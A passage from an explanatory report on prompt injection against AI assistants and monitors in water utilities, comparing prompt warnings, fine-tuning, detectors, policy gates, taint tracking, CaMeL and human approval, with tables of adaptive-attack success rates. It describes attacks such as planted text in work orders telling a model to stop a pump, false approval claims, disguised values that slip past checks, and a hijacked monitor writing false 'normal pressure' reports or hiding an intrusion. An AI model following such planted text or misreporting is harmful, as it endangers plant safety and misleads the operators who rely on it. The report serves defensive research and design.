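The more important unknown is what utilities allow those systems to do. Counting the AI monitors that can close alerts without human review, and the AI assistants that can write to equipment, would be more useful for judging the danger than another demonstration on a mock pump. If one widely sold product were given either ability, an attacker could reuse the same wording against many of its customers. The FBI and EPA saw a similar pattern in the summer attacks, where contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways.

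One well-documented attempt, even a failed one, would also help if investigators published the route the planted text took and how the model responded. Utilities could look for such attempts now by searching their stored logs, work orders and customer reports for text that seems to address an AI system or explain away an intrusion. If a broad search found almost nothing, the lack of known cases would be much stronger evidence that attackers are not yet interested.

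## How far can a model be trained or prompted to resist?

An AI assistant that ignored every planted instruction would depend much less on safeguards in the surrounding software. Developers try to make assistants resist these instructions by wording the prompt carefully, training the model, and screening what it reads. These defences stop many simple attacks, but researchers disagree about how well they can work against an attacker who keeps trying.

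### Prompts, training and detectors

The easiest defence is to warn the model in the system prompt to ignore commands in documents and tool results. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested such warnings. They also tested delimiters around each tool result, which separate it from the rest of the input, and sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the tool result so that a legitimate instruction comes last.

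Microsoft uses a form of marking called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* (2026). *IterInject* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, describes it as special markers around tool outputs, combined with a system prompt that sets priorities. The marked fields that Pandey and Bhujang tried on log entries are a simpler version of the same idea, and a model can ignore the markers in either version.

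OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains that each part of the input has a level of privilege: system, developer, user or tool response. The model learns to follow the higher level when instructions conflict, so an Eastmere operator's request would outrank a command in a work order. The hierarchy is less useful against false statements, because they contain no instruction that could conflict with the operator's.

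Other researchers fine-tune models, which means training them further on chosen examples. StruQ puts the instruction and the data in separate marked sections, plants commands in some of the data, and trains the model to answer only the real instruction. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to the same input, which contains a planted command, and trains the model to favour the answer that does the user's task over the one that obeys the command.

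A detector is separate software that looks for attacks in the text passing to or from the main model. Many detectors are small language models trained on ordinary text and known injections. Some ask a larger model whether a passage contains an attack. Others measure perplexity, which is high when a sequence of words is improbable, as in the gibberish that some automated attacks produce.

MELON, a more complex detector, runs the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, planted text probably caused it, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

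### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

Developers have often tested these defences on a fixed collection of attack texts. A low attack success rate shows that the defence stops those texts, but not that it would stop an adaptive attacker, who tries new wording when one attempt fails. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 14 of the 37 attack papers used automated search to find effective wording, while tests of defences still relied mainly on handwritten templates.

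In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes several texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best texts to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites promising texts. In another, the program also trains the model that writes them, rewarding it for successful attacks. The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

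Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most had reported attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Two of the defences mainly address jailbreaking. The table shows the results of the automated attacks against the other ten.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
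| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Fine-tuning on separated data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

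In tests on a fixed set of attacks, as few as 1 per cent had got through spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2 per cent had got through Meta SecAlign. One text that defeated sandwiching shows why repeating the user's request is of little help. It presented the attacker's action as a step required before the user's task, so the model could carry it out while still working on the task.

Detectors missed many injections that looked like ordinary business text. One injection described deleting a file as a record-keeping step under a new company policy. A stricter detector would catch more of these injections but would also block more of the real procedures in a utility's records.

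Unlike a stranger writing in Eastmere's logs, the attackers in these tests had ample computing power and feedback on their attempts, including the detectors' confidence scores. The rates therefore measure how each defence fares against a well-equipped opponent, not how often a real attempt would work. But a real attacker could get similar feedback by practising on another copy of the same product. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one layer of defence, because they are easy to install and stop some crude attacks.

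Earlier in 2025, Zhan and colleagues broke eight defences, succeeding more than 50 per cent of the time against each. One detector flagged 61 per cent of the original attacks, but only 1 per cent of the adapted ones against one model and 10 per cent against another. This is weaker evidence about current products because both models were small and the attackers had full access to their internal calculations, which they used to find effective strings of text. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research found this technique less effective on larger and newer models.

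### How current models score

Leading laboratories now train their models against stronger attackers. Wallace and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside several defending models. The attacker earned a reward for each successful injection, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting injections and finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6.

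Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs a public contest in which people attack leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the late 2025 contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, the planted text had to make the model take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its answer. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so their task was easier than a real attacker's. Gray Swan had held five more rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

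Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's testing, includes results from a related benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the figures. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and screen control.

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a much more persistent attacker. On each of 100 scenarios, 16 copies of an attacking model worked in pairs, shared notes, and had up to 320 attempts between them. The copies tried to make the target model call a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. A model may refuse to delete files because deletion looks dangerous, so harmless goals are a better test of whether it follows planted instructions. Harmless goals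 are also closer to Eastmere's problem, because stopping a pump is often a normal action.

The table also includes the agent tests by Gong and colleagues, in which the planted text contained an instruction to make a small, wrong change to the user's task. Each rate is the percentage of attempts or scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
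| Gray Swan contest, late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 scenarios, in about 12,000 attempts overall |
| Gray Swan contest, late 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | All 37 scenarios, in about 19,600 attempts overall |
| Benchmark in Anthropic's system card | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Benchmark in Anthropic's system card | Muse Spark | – | 16.5% within 15 |
| Benchmark in Anthropic's system card | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% within 15 |
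| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon | – | 13% within 150, 34% within 320 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 66% within 150, 90% within 320 |
| Google DeepMind | GLM-5.3 | – | 99% within 150, 99% within 320 |
| Small wrong changes (AgentDojo tasks) | Claude Opus 5 | 3.4% | 7.5% within 3 |
| Small wrong changes (AgentDojo tasks) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7% | 32.4% within 3 |

These tests are too different to rank Gemini models against Claude models, but they show how much the result depends on the attacker. Attacks replayed from the Gray Swan contest succeed against recent Gemini models less than 1 per cent of the time. When weaker models devised new attacks against Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted all 150 attempts in nearly every scenario. When the attacker was another copy of Argon, it did so in only 87 per cent of scenarios.

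Google's researchers tested Gemini without the separate protections that normally surround it, so a finished product might do better. In a smaller test with those protections on and a weaker attacker, the older Gemini 3.6 Flash still failed in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

The open models did far worse. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each withstood all 150 attempts in no more than 5 per cent of scenarios. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, so a utility that wants to keep plant data away from outside cloud services might choose one. It would then give up much of the resistance of the best commercial models.

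Training against GPT-Red has not clearly improved OpenAI's results on every test. On the benchmark in Anthropic's card, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts about as often against GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0 per cent) as against GPT-5.5 (20.8 per cent). This comparison comes from a competitor. OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 its most robust model, and Wallace and colleagues report high robustness across OpenAI's own tests.

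Anthropic also reported that no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios are representative, with only 129 of them the true failure rate could be as high as about 2 per cent.

For an AI monitor, the most relevant attacks are probably those that make an answer slightly wrong. Gong and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign, which its developers had fine-tuned to resist injection. Within three attempts, it followed unrelated commands on 3.2 per cent of documents but accepted small false changes on 36.7 per cent. Similarly, in the paperwork tests by Watson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly half of the falsifications but obeyed none of the crude overrides and only 5 per cent of requests to leave something out.

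Gong and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning off and Claude Opus 5 with reasoning set low, so both might do better in normal use.

Staff shouldn't rely on a model to alert them to an attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering many kinds of agent task, 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded on average, and no model explicitly refused in more than 1.0 per cent of runs. A model that resists an attack may carry on with its task, leaving staff unaware of the attempt.

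### What repetition adds

A low success rate per attempt can still leave a serious risk. PYMNTS describes the 1 per cent rate that Anthropic measured against one adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1 per cent rate, the chance over 100 attempts is about 63 per cent. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2 per cent, it would be about 18 per cent over 100 attempts and about 86 per cent over 1,000.

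Real attempts are seldom independent. The table compares the formula with measured rates for three Claude models.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

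The Opus 4.5 figures come from a separate Gray Swan test with much stronger attacks than the average contest entry. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* presents them as general results, while VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* attributes them to coding tasks.

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts because some tasks and wordings are much more vulnerable than others. In the Gray Swan contest, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5 per cent chance of success, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about 30 of the 37 scenarios. They succeeded in only 13, although part of the gap may be because participants didn't spread their attempts evenly.

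At the extreme, a 1 per cent success rate could mean that an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the others. A hundred attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would still have only a 1 per cent chance of success. Similarly, sending identical text 100 times to a model with its randomness set to zero is little more likely to succeed than sending it once.

An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of attempts, an attacking model succeeded more often when it revised its text based on each result than when it wrote every attempt separately.

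The Google DeepMind results also suggest that attackers learn from earlier attempts. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13 per cent of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 per cent within 320. If the later attempts had been only as effective as the earlier ones, the second figure would have been about 26 per cent. With only 100 scenarios, some of the difference could be chance.

An outsider can make many attempts through logs because each request to a public website takes almost no effort and can create a new entry. One request every 15 minutes makes 672 a week. If each had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in that week would be about 74 per cent. A note in Eastmere's maintenance records offers fewer chances, because the assistant reads it only when an operator's question retrieves it.

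The danger depends on what one successful injection can do. If the model that reads the logs can also change a setting, one may be enough to cause harm. If the model only labels entries one at a time, a successful injection hides one entry and leaves the failed attempts visible. Staff who notice those attempts can block the sender, and an outsider who gets no feedback can't improve the wordings that nearly worked.

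### Can a better model solve the problem?

The main reason for optimism is that models are becoming more resistant. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. Wallace and colleagues expect each stronger defender to help train a stronger attacker, which can then improve the next defender, but they write that robustness remains far from solved.

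The pessimistic case starts from Wang and colleagues' account that models have no firm barrier between trusted and untrusted text. Training can make a model obey planted text less often, but this account gives no reason to expect the rate to reach zero. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

This is a strong argument against any promise of complete protection, but it doesn't rule out very low failure rates. A careful human clerk also reads real and forged instructions on the same sheet of paper, but rarely obeys the forged ones.

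Attackers benefit from better models too. When Kurakin and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the share of scenarios in which a target model resisted all 150 attempts fell from 42.1 to 23.1 per cent, averaged across seven target models. Utilities often keep control equipment in service for many years. If they keep a model that long, it could become much easier to fool as attackers adopt better models, even if it resists current attackers.

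A model can also resist by paying less attention to what it reads, which makes it less useful. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks where the right action depends on what the agent finds along the way. None gave strong protection while keeping the agent useful and fast, and some made the agent give up on complex tasks.

The two sides disagree less about what to do now. Kurakin and colleagues advise against relying on the model's training alone, and Dziemian and colleagues call for defences in the system around the model. Several of the researchers who broke the 12 defences also helped design CaMeL, which uses ordinary software to restrict an agent.

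## How can unauthorised actions be blocked outside the model?

A policy gate is ordinary software that sits between a language model and its tools. It compares each tool call with fixed rules and either passes it on or refuses it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) describes this principle as treating a model's outputs as proposals instead of commands.

The gate receives only the name of a tool and some values, not the work order or web page that influenced the model, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. If the rules are right and every call goes through the gate, it blocks unauthorised calls however often the model follows planted text.

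Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, trace the idea of blocking unauthorised actions outside the model to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. That study described a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt to use a protected resource. They compare a hijacked assistant to a "confused deputy", a 1988 term for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

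A gate works only if the assistant has no other way to reach the equipment. *TwinGridShield* (2026) proposes a design for power grids in which the model holds no credentials for the equipment, so its commands can't bypass the gate. At Eastmere, the gate's software would hold the SCADA password. The assistant would also have to lose any general-purpose tool, such as one that runs scripts, that could reach SCADA by another path.

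The rules also have to be in software. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please", and recommends them for guiding a model but not for enforcing a policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested an agent whose prompt told it not to leak data. The agent sent secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials because the planted text described a compulsory audit.

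### Taking away the write tool

Suppose a clerk at Eastmere pastes a customer's report into a work order, and the report contains an instruction to stop the supply pump. The tank is at 4 metres. An operator asks the assistant why the pump tripped twice in the night. The assistant retrieves the work order, and the model proposes a call that writes "off" to the pump's override tag. If no gate blocks the call, the pump stops and stays off.

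The simplest protection is to give the assistant no tools with write access. The model can still propose a write command, but no software exists to carry it out. The assistant might still wrongly advise the operator to stop the pump, but the pump would keep running unless the operator followed that advice. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) suggests a similar division of work. In one of its proposed designs, the model makes at most one recommendation an hour, and the PLC or a conventional control program sets the final values within limits on how fast and how often they can change.

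*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this protection hinders staff who need the tool. It uses 130 invented scenarios about running computer networks. In each, a model reads a ticket, alert, log or chat message and chooses one of six mock tools, one of which changes a device's configuration. Eighty scenarios contain planted text, 40 are ordinary work, and 10 are changes approved by the organisation. Testing three small open models gave 240 attack runs and 30 runs with approved changes.

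Without a defence, the models took an unsafe action in 82.5 per cent of the attack runs. Blocking the configuration tool cut this to 5 per cent, but it also blocked all 30 approved changes. In all the remaining unsafe actions, the model read a confidential map of the network. A utility that removes its write tools therefore still needs rules about what the assistant may read and where it may send the results.

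A utility that wants only answers from its assistant can remove the write tool and lose almost no useful function. Removing it is also hard to get wrong, because no one has to write a rule for each tag.

### Allowed tools and allowed values

Eastmere's staff use the assistant to stop the pump, so a list of allowed tools would have to include the write tool, and the injected call would pass that check.

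Next, the gate could check the tag and the value, as the software on the air-drying plant in *Narrow and Deep* does. The override tag is on Eastmere's list of tags the assistant may write to, and "off" is one of the tag's two permitted values, so the call passes this check too.

A gate can also predict what a command will do. TwinGridShield does this with a model of the grid, like the checking program that Zhou and colleagues tested. Eastmere's engineers could use a simple model of the tank, in which the level falls by half a metre an hour when the pump is off. A check that predicted only one hour ahead would allow the injected command, because the level would still be 3.5 metres, well inside the normal range. A four-hour prediction would reach the 2-metre alarm, so the gate would refuse the command, but it would also refuse to stop the pump for a long repair.

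Strict limits can also obstruct normal work. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) placed a gate with nine limits between a language model and a simulated distillation column, whose setpoints the model could change every five minutes. The gate corrected 318 harmful proposals, but in 534 of its 590 interventions the column's own operating target was at a safety limit, so the gate also obstructed sound operation.

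An attacker may also try to write a forbidden value in a form that the check doesn't recognise. A program that compares numbers might let through a number that arrives as text, for example, or might miss a forbidden name if the capital letters differ. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 attack variants, many of which use tricks like these, and counted how many each of four gates would admit:

- A list of allowed tools would admit 27.
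- Simple checks on values would admit 18.
- Hardened checks, which allow for the known tricks, would admit 6.
- Permissions tied to the user's request would admit 1.

The difference between 18 and 6 comes entirely from the quality of the code. A utility can't tell from a product's description how well its "value checks" are coded, so it should ask the supplier how they handle badly formed values.

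### Permissions tied to the request

The operator at Eastmere asked a question that the assistant can answer by reading tags and searching records. A gate that ties permissions to the request therefore allows only those two actions for this session. It refuses the call to stop the pump because the operator did not ask for it. The call's tag and value are both acceptable, and the gate would have allowed the same call if the operator had asked the assistant to stop the pump.

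Aljumaily and colleagues tested this kind of gate with two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the larger Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five tools read material such as files, emails and web pages, and seven take actions, including one that writes a setpoint. In each attack episode, the model read a tool's output that contained a planted instruction and then had up to six turns to act. The researchers ran 156 attack episodes and 78 ordinary ones for each combination of defence and model.

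The table shows the percentage of attack episodes in which the model proposed the attacker's call and, separately, the percentage in which the attacker reached the goal.

| Defence | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: carried out | 7B: proposed | 7B: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 66 | 86 | 86 |
| Warning in the prompt | 65 | 65 | 55 | 55 |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47 | 42 | 42 | 40 |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
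| Gate: allowed tools | 63 | 42 | 88 | 67 |
| Gate: simple value checks | 67 | 10 | 81 | 21 |
| Gate: hardened value checks | 67 | 9 | 81 | 22 |
| Gate: permissions tied to the request | 64 | 1.3 | 84 | 7.7 |
| Request-bound gate, spotlighting and a detector | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the request-bound gate in place, both models still proposed the attacker's call in most episodes, but the gate allowed very few of them. In the 14 episodes where an attack got through, the user had asked for a report and the planted text changed its contents.

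Simple and hardened checks did about equally well here because the models didn't disguise their values. In a simulation where the attacker disguised them and had up to 25 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 84.6 per cent of campaigns against the simple checks and 30.8 per cent against the hardened ones.

The detector stopped every attack on the larger model, which the gate alone did not. But the attack texts were fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt have evaded most detectors. An adaptive attacker can make the model propose more bad calls, but that doesn't change which calls a request-bound gate permits.

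The gate didn't stop the models from doing their ordinary work. The larger model completed 99 per cent of tasks with or without it. The smaller model's completion rate rose from 50 to 71 per cent with the gate, because without it the model took actions nobody had requested in 40 per cent of ordinary episodes, and the gate blocked these too. Adding spotlighting and a detector to the gate reduced the smaller model's completion rate to 44 per cent.

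These results overstate how well the gate works, because Aljumaily and colleagues used the same list of permissions for each task both to run the gate and to score the attacks. The gate could hardly fail on the actions they had thought of. In real use, someone has to work out what each request permits, and may forget a rule. In the researchers' simulation, a fully compromised model caused harm averaging 0.69 out of 10 when the rules were complete, and 1.62 when each rule had a one-in-five chance of being missing.

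### Who decides what a request permits?

Eastmere could give operators a short menu with entries such as "ask a question", "stop the pump" and "change a setpoint", each with its own fixed permissions. The operator would choose outside the conversation, where planted text can't alter the choice. This would work better in a plant than in an office, because a plant has a limited number of tags and sensible values. Aljumaily and colleagues also consider setpoint and configuration tools among the easiest to write fixed rules for.

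A menu is less helpful when the assistant has to choose between actions. If the operator asks it to "fix the low pressure", the right action to permit might be starting a pump, changing a setpoint or doing nothing. If the model decides after reading the maintenance records, whoever wrote them can influence the decision.

Permission can also come from an approval record in a separate system. The gate in NetInjectBench allows a configuration change only if such a record names the same tool, device and change, has an approved status and a request number, and covers the current maintenance window. If any of these is missing or wrong, the software takes a harmless action instead, such as fetching logs.

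With this gate, Shayoni and colleagues recorded no unsafe actions in 240 attack runs, so the true rate for attacks of this kind is probably below about 1.6 per cent. The gate also let through all 30 approved changes. The best model-based defence used a second model call to judge the proposed action without seeing the planted text, but 10 per cent of attack runs were still unsafe. With warnings in the prompt, between 18 and 26 per cent were unsafe.

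Some of the planted texts claimed that a manager or supplier had already approved the change. Scenarios with these false claims of authority worked on the undefended models 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.5 per cent for crude orders. The claims did not work against the gate because they appeared in a ticket and not in the approval record.

This result depends on the attacker being unable to change the approval record, which the researchers assumed but did not test. If Eastmere kept its approvals in the same database as its maintenance notes, a clerk who pasted in a customer's text might put a false approval where the gate looks for real ones. The records must also be current, because the gate would still accept an approval that someone forgot to cancel.

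### Taint tracking

Taint tracking software marks a session as tainted once it includes untrusted material, such as a web page or a customer's report, and applies stricter rules to whatever follows. At Eastmere, the gate could refuse every write in a tainted session, which would block the order to stop the pump even if someone had given the session too much permission.

The stricter rules don't have to stop all work. One policy in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* lets an agent read any file and blocks outgoing email only after both untrusted text and sensitive data have entered the session. The combination is dangerous because the untrusted text could contain instructions to send the data out.

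Marking whole sessions as tainted is crude, because an assistant at Eastmere reads maintenance records for almost every question. Nearly every session would soon be tainted, and operators could rarely use the write tool. To give a command, they could open a fresh session in which the assistant reads no free text. Any notes the assistant kept from earlier sessions would also need labels.

Finer systems label each piece of data. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use the rule that a new document inherits the labels of everything that went into it:

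L(new) ⊇ L(source 1) ∪ L(source 2) ∪ … ∪ L(source k)

If one of ten records came from a customer, a summary of all ten would therefore carry the customer's label, even if it didn't use that record. This produces false warnings, but the software can't inspect the model to see which records affected its answer. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone."

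Taint tracking fails when the labels are wrong, for example if Eastmere's software trusts the work order because a clerk created it. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a system that lost all its taint marks still had the full protection of the underlying gate. Relaxing other rules after adding taint tracking can therefore leave a utility less protected if the tracking fails. With a weaker gate, requiring fewer human approvals and relying on taint instead raised the rate of severe actions from 1.7 to 7.7 per cent when the tracking failed.

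### CaMeL, the fullest design

CaMeL combines a fixed plan, labels on data and a gate. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describe how it works. Suppose an Eastmere operator asks the assistant to find the pump's last service date and email it to a contractor.

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. The program searches the records, extracts a date and sends an email. The planning model never sees the records themselves.
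2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the records that the search returns.
3. A second model, in quarantine with no tools, reads the records and extracts the date.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

The order to stop the pump reaches only the quarantined model. That model has no tools, and the program contains no line that writes a tag, so the order cannot take effect. The labels protect against a different attack, in which planted text changes the data without changing the plan. If the program had to look up the contractor's address in a record, a planted address could divert the email. A policy could block plant data from being sent to an address from an untrusted source.

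CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office, banking and travel tasks, according to Aljumaily and colleagues, while an undefended system solved 84 per cent. The drop in completed tasks may be larger in industrial work. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark on managing industrial assets, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points.

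Because the planning model makes its plan before reading any results, engineers must document the form each tool's results will take. Context-dependent tasks, such as following a start-up procedure, are a larger difficulty because the planning model isn't allowed to read the steps. Wang and colleagues found that agents with defences that control their actions could cost up to three times as much to run as undefended agents.

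CaMeL also does not prevent what Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. If the operator says "stop the pump if the records show that the inlet valve is closed", the program contains a line that stops the pump. An attacker can trigger that line by putting a false note in the records that the valve is closed, without adding any new action to the program. Eastmere could avoid this by having the program read the valve's position from a tag instead of the records.

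The protection can also fail when several agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent included a summary of the data in its message to the next, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the data to an outsider. The researchers prevented this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On a set of fixed attacks, the average success rate fell from 12.9 per cent without CaMeL to 0.2 per cent with it, and to zero with the separate channels. A utility with agents from several suppliers would need every agent to keep instructions and data separate.

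Researchers have rarely tested such designs against attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, against one defence outside the model, ordinary attacks succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time and adaptive attacks 2.6 per cent. The result is preliminary, with a sample size of three, and the study did not test CaMeL.

### Human approval

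Eastmere could also require an operator to approve every write. The operator who asked about the night's trips would then see a request to stop the pump and might well wonder why. But the planted text may include a reason, such as a leaking seal, and the assistant may repeat it.

Hossain and colleagues measured how well people judge such requests. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an AI agent, half of them harmful. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, with each group using a different screen.

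| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

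With the ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the harmful requests. Better information helped a lot, although the difference between the last two screens may be due to chance. Even on the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media, so trained operators might do better with a pump they know. But the volunteers had only 12 decisions to make, and an operator who sees such requests every day may pay less attention to them.

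Many people stop reviewing approval requests altogether, like the engineer in veganmosfet's story, who had chosen to always accept tool calls. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents that work with files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't contain enough information for the user to decide.

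A hijacked assistant can also repeat a request after the operator refuses it. If each harmful request had an independent 24 per cent chance of approval, the operator would approve at least one of three about 56 per cent of the time. At the ordinary prompt's approval rate of 55 per cent, that figure would rise to about 91 per cent. A real operator might become suspicious after the first request, or might approve a later one to make the requests stop.

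Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a human reviewer who at first catches about 90 per cent of harmful requests but does worse when tired or when the requests keep coming. They did not test real people, and results from Hossain and colleagues' volunteers suggest that 90 per cent is optimistic for an ordinary approval prompt. With taint tracking and the reviewer but no gate, a fully compromised model got a severe action through in every episode. It still did so in 92.6 per cent of episodes when the reviewer never tired, because one mistake by the reviewer was enough.

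Limiting the number of approval requests per episode helps. In simulation, the rate of severe actions fell to 17.3 per cent with a cap of one request, but was 37.4 per cent with a cap of two and 73.2 per cent with a cap of four. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, give a formal way to build such a cap. They treat approvals and budgets as tokens that an action uses up, and the software refuses any call that lacks the tokens it needs. However, a cap can also block a legitimate request made after the allowance has run out.

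In the simulation, human approval helped more behind the request-bound gate, but only for minor actions in tainted sessions. Asking a person to approve severe actions made no difference, because the gate had already refused all the unauthorised ones. Asking for approval of minor actions cut the compromised model's success rate from 23.1 to 8.7 per cent and added about one approval request for every two ordinary tasks. This suggests using people to check what the gate can't judge, such as whether a report is true.

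For Eastmere, approval would be a reasonable extra check on stopping the pump if the request shows what the operator originally asked for, but it would be a poor substitute for a gate.

### A permitted report with false contents

In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, 14 attacks got past the request-bound gate, all in one task where the user had asked for a report on pressure. The gate allowed the model to write the report, and the planted text made the model state falsely that the pressure was normal. If the researchers spread the episodes evenly, each task had 12, so the larger model must have written the false report every time. The true number of successful attacks may be higher, because the scoring looked for an exact phrase and missed false reports that were worded differently.

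Better checks on values can't stop the assistant from writing false statements. A gate can confirm that the assistant wrote to the right file and sent it to the right person, but it has no rule for deciding whether a sentence is true. CaMeL has the same limit, because its quarantined model can write a false summary without calling any tool. NetInjectBench counts unsafe actions but doesn't score misleading explanations, so its result of zero unsafe actions doesn't show whether the explanations were accurate.

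Aljumaily and colleagues rated the false report as low harm. Their scale gives each tool a fixed score out of 10, so writing a file scores 3 whatever the file says, while changing a setpoint scores 9. The compromised model's average harm of 0.69 corresponds to three successful attacks, each scoring 3, across 13 tasks. If a false report scored 9, the average would be about 2.1 with the same gate and attacks. The researchers acknowledge that an operator might consider a false report more harmful, and suggest requiring approval for more actions in that case.

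A false report of normal pressure could stop a water utility from sending a repair crew to a leaking main. False reports are the only direct harm an injection can cause through Eastmere's AI monitor, and a policy gate would let through a shift summary that omits an intruder just as it would let through an accurate one.

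## How can alerts and alarms be protected from suppression?

A policy gate can't protect Eastmere's AI monitor because the monitor's only output is a summary. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a model without tools can still delay the response to an intrusion by writing a wrong label or summary.

Some AI monitors can close alerts. Closing an alert is an action, so ordinary software can block it. Designs to protect alerts from suppression limit what the monitor can do to an alert and make what it writes easier to check.

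### Raising priority without lowering it

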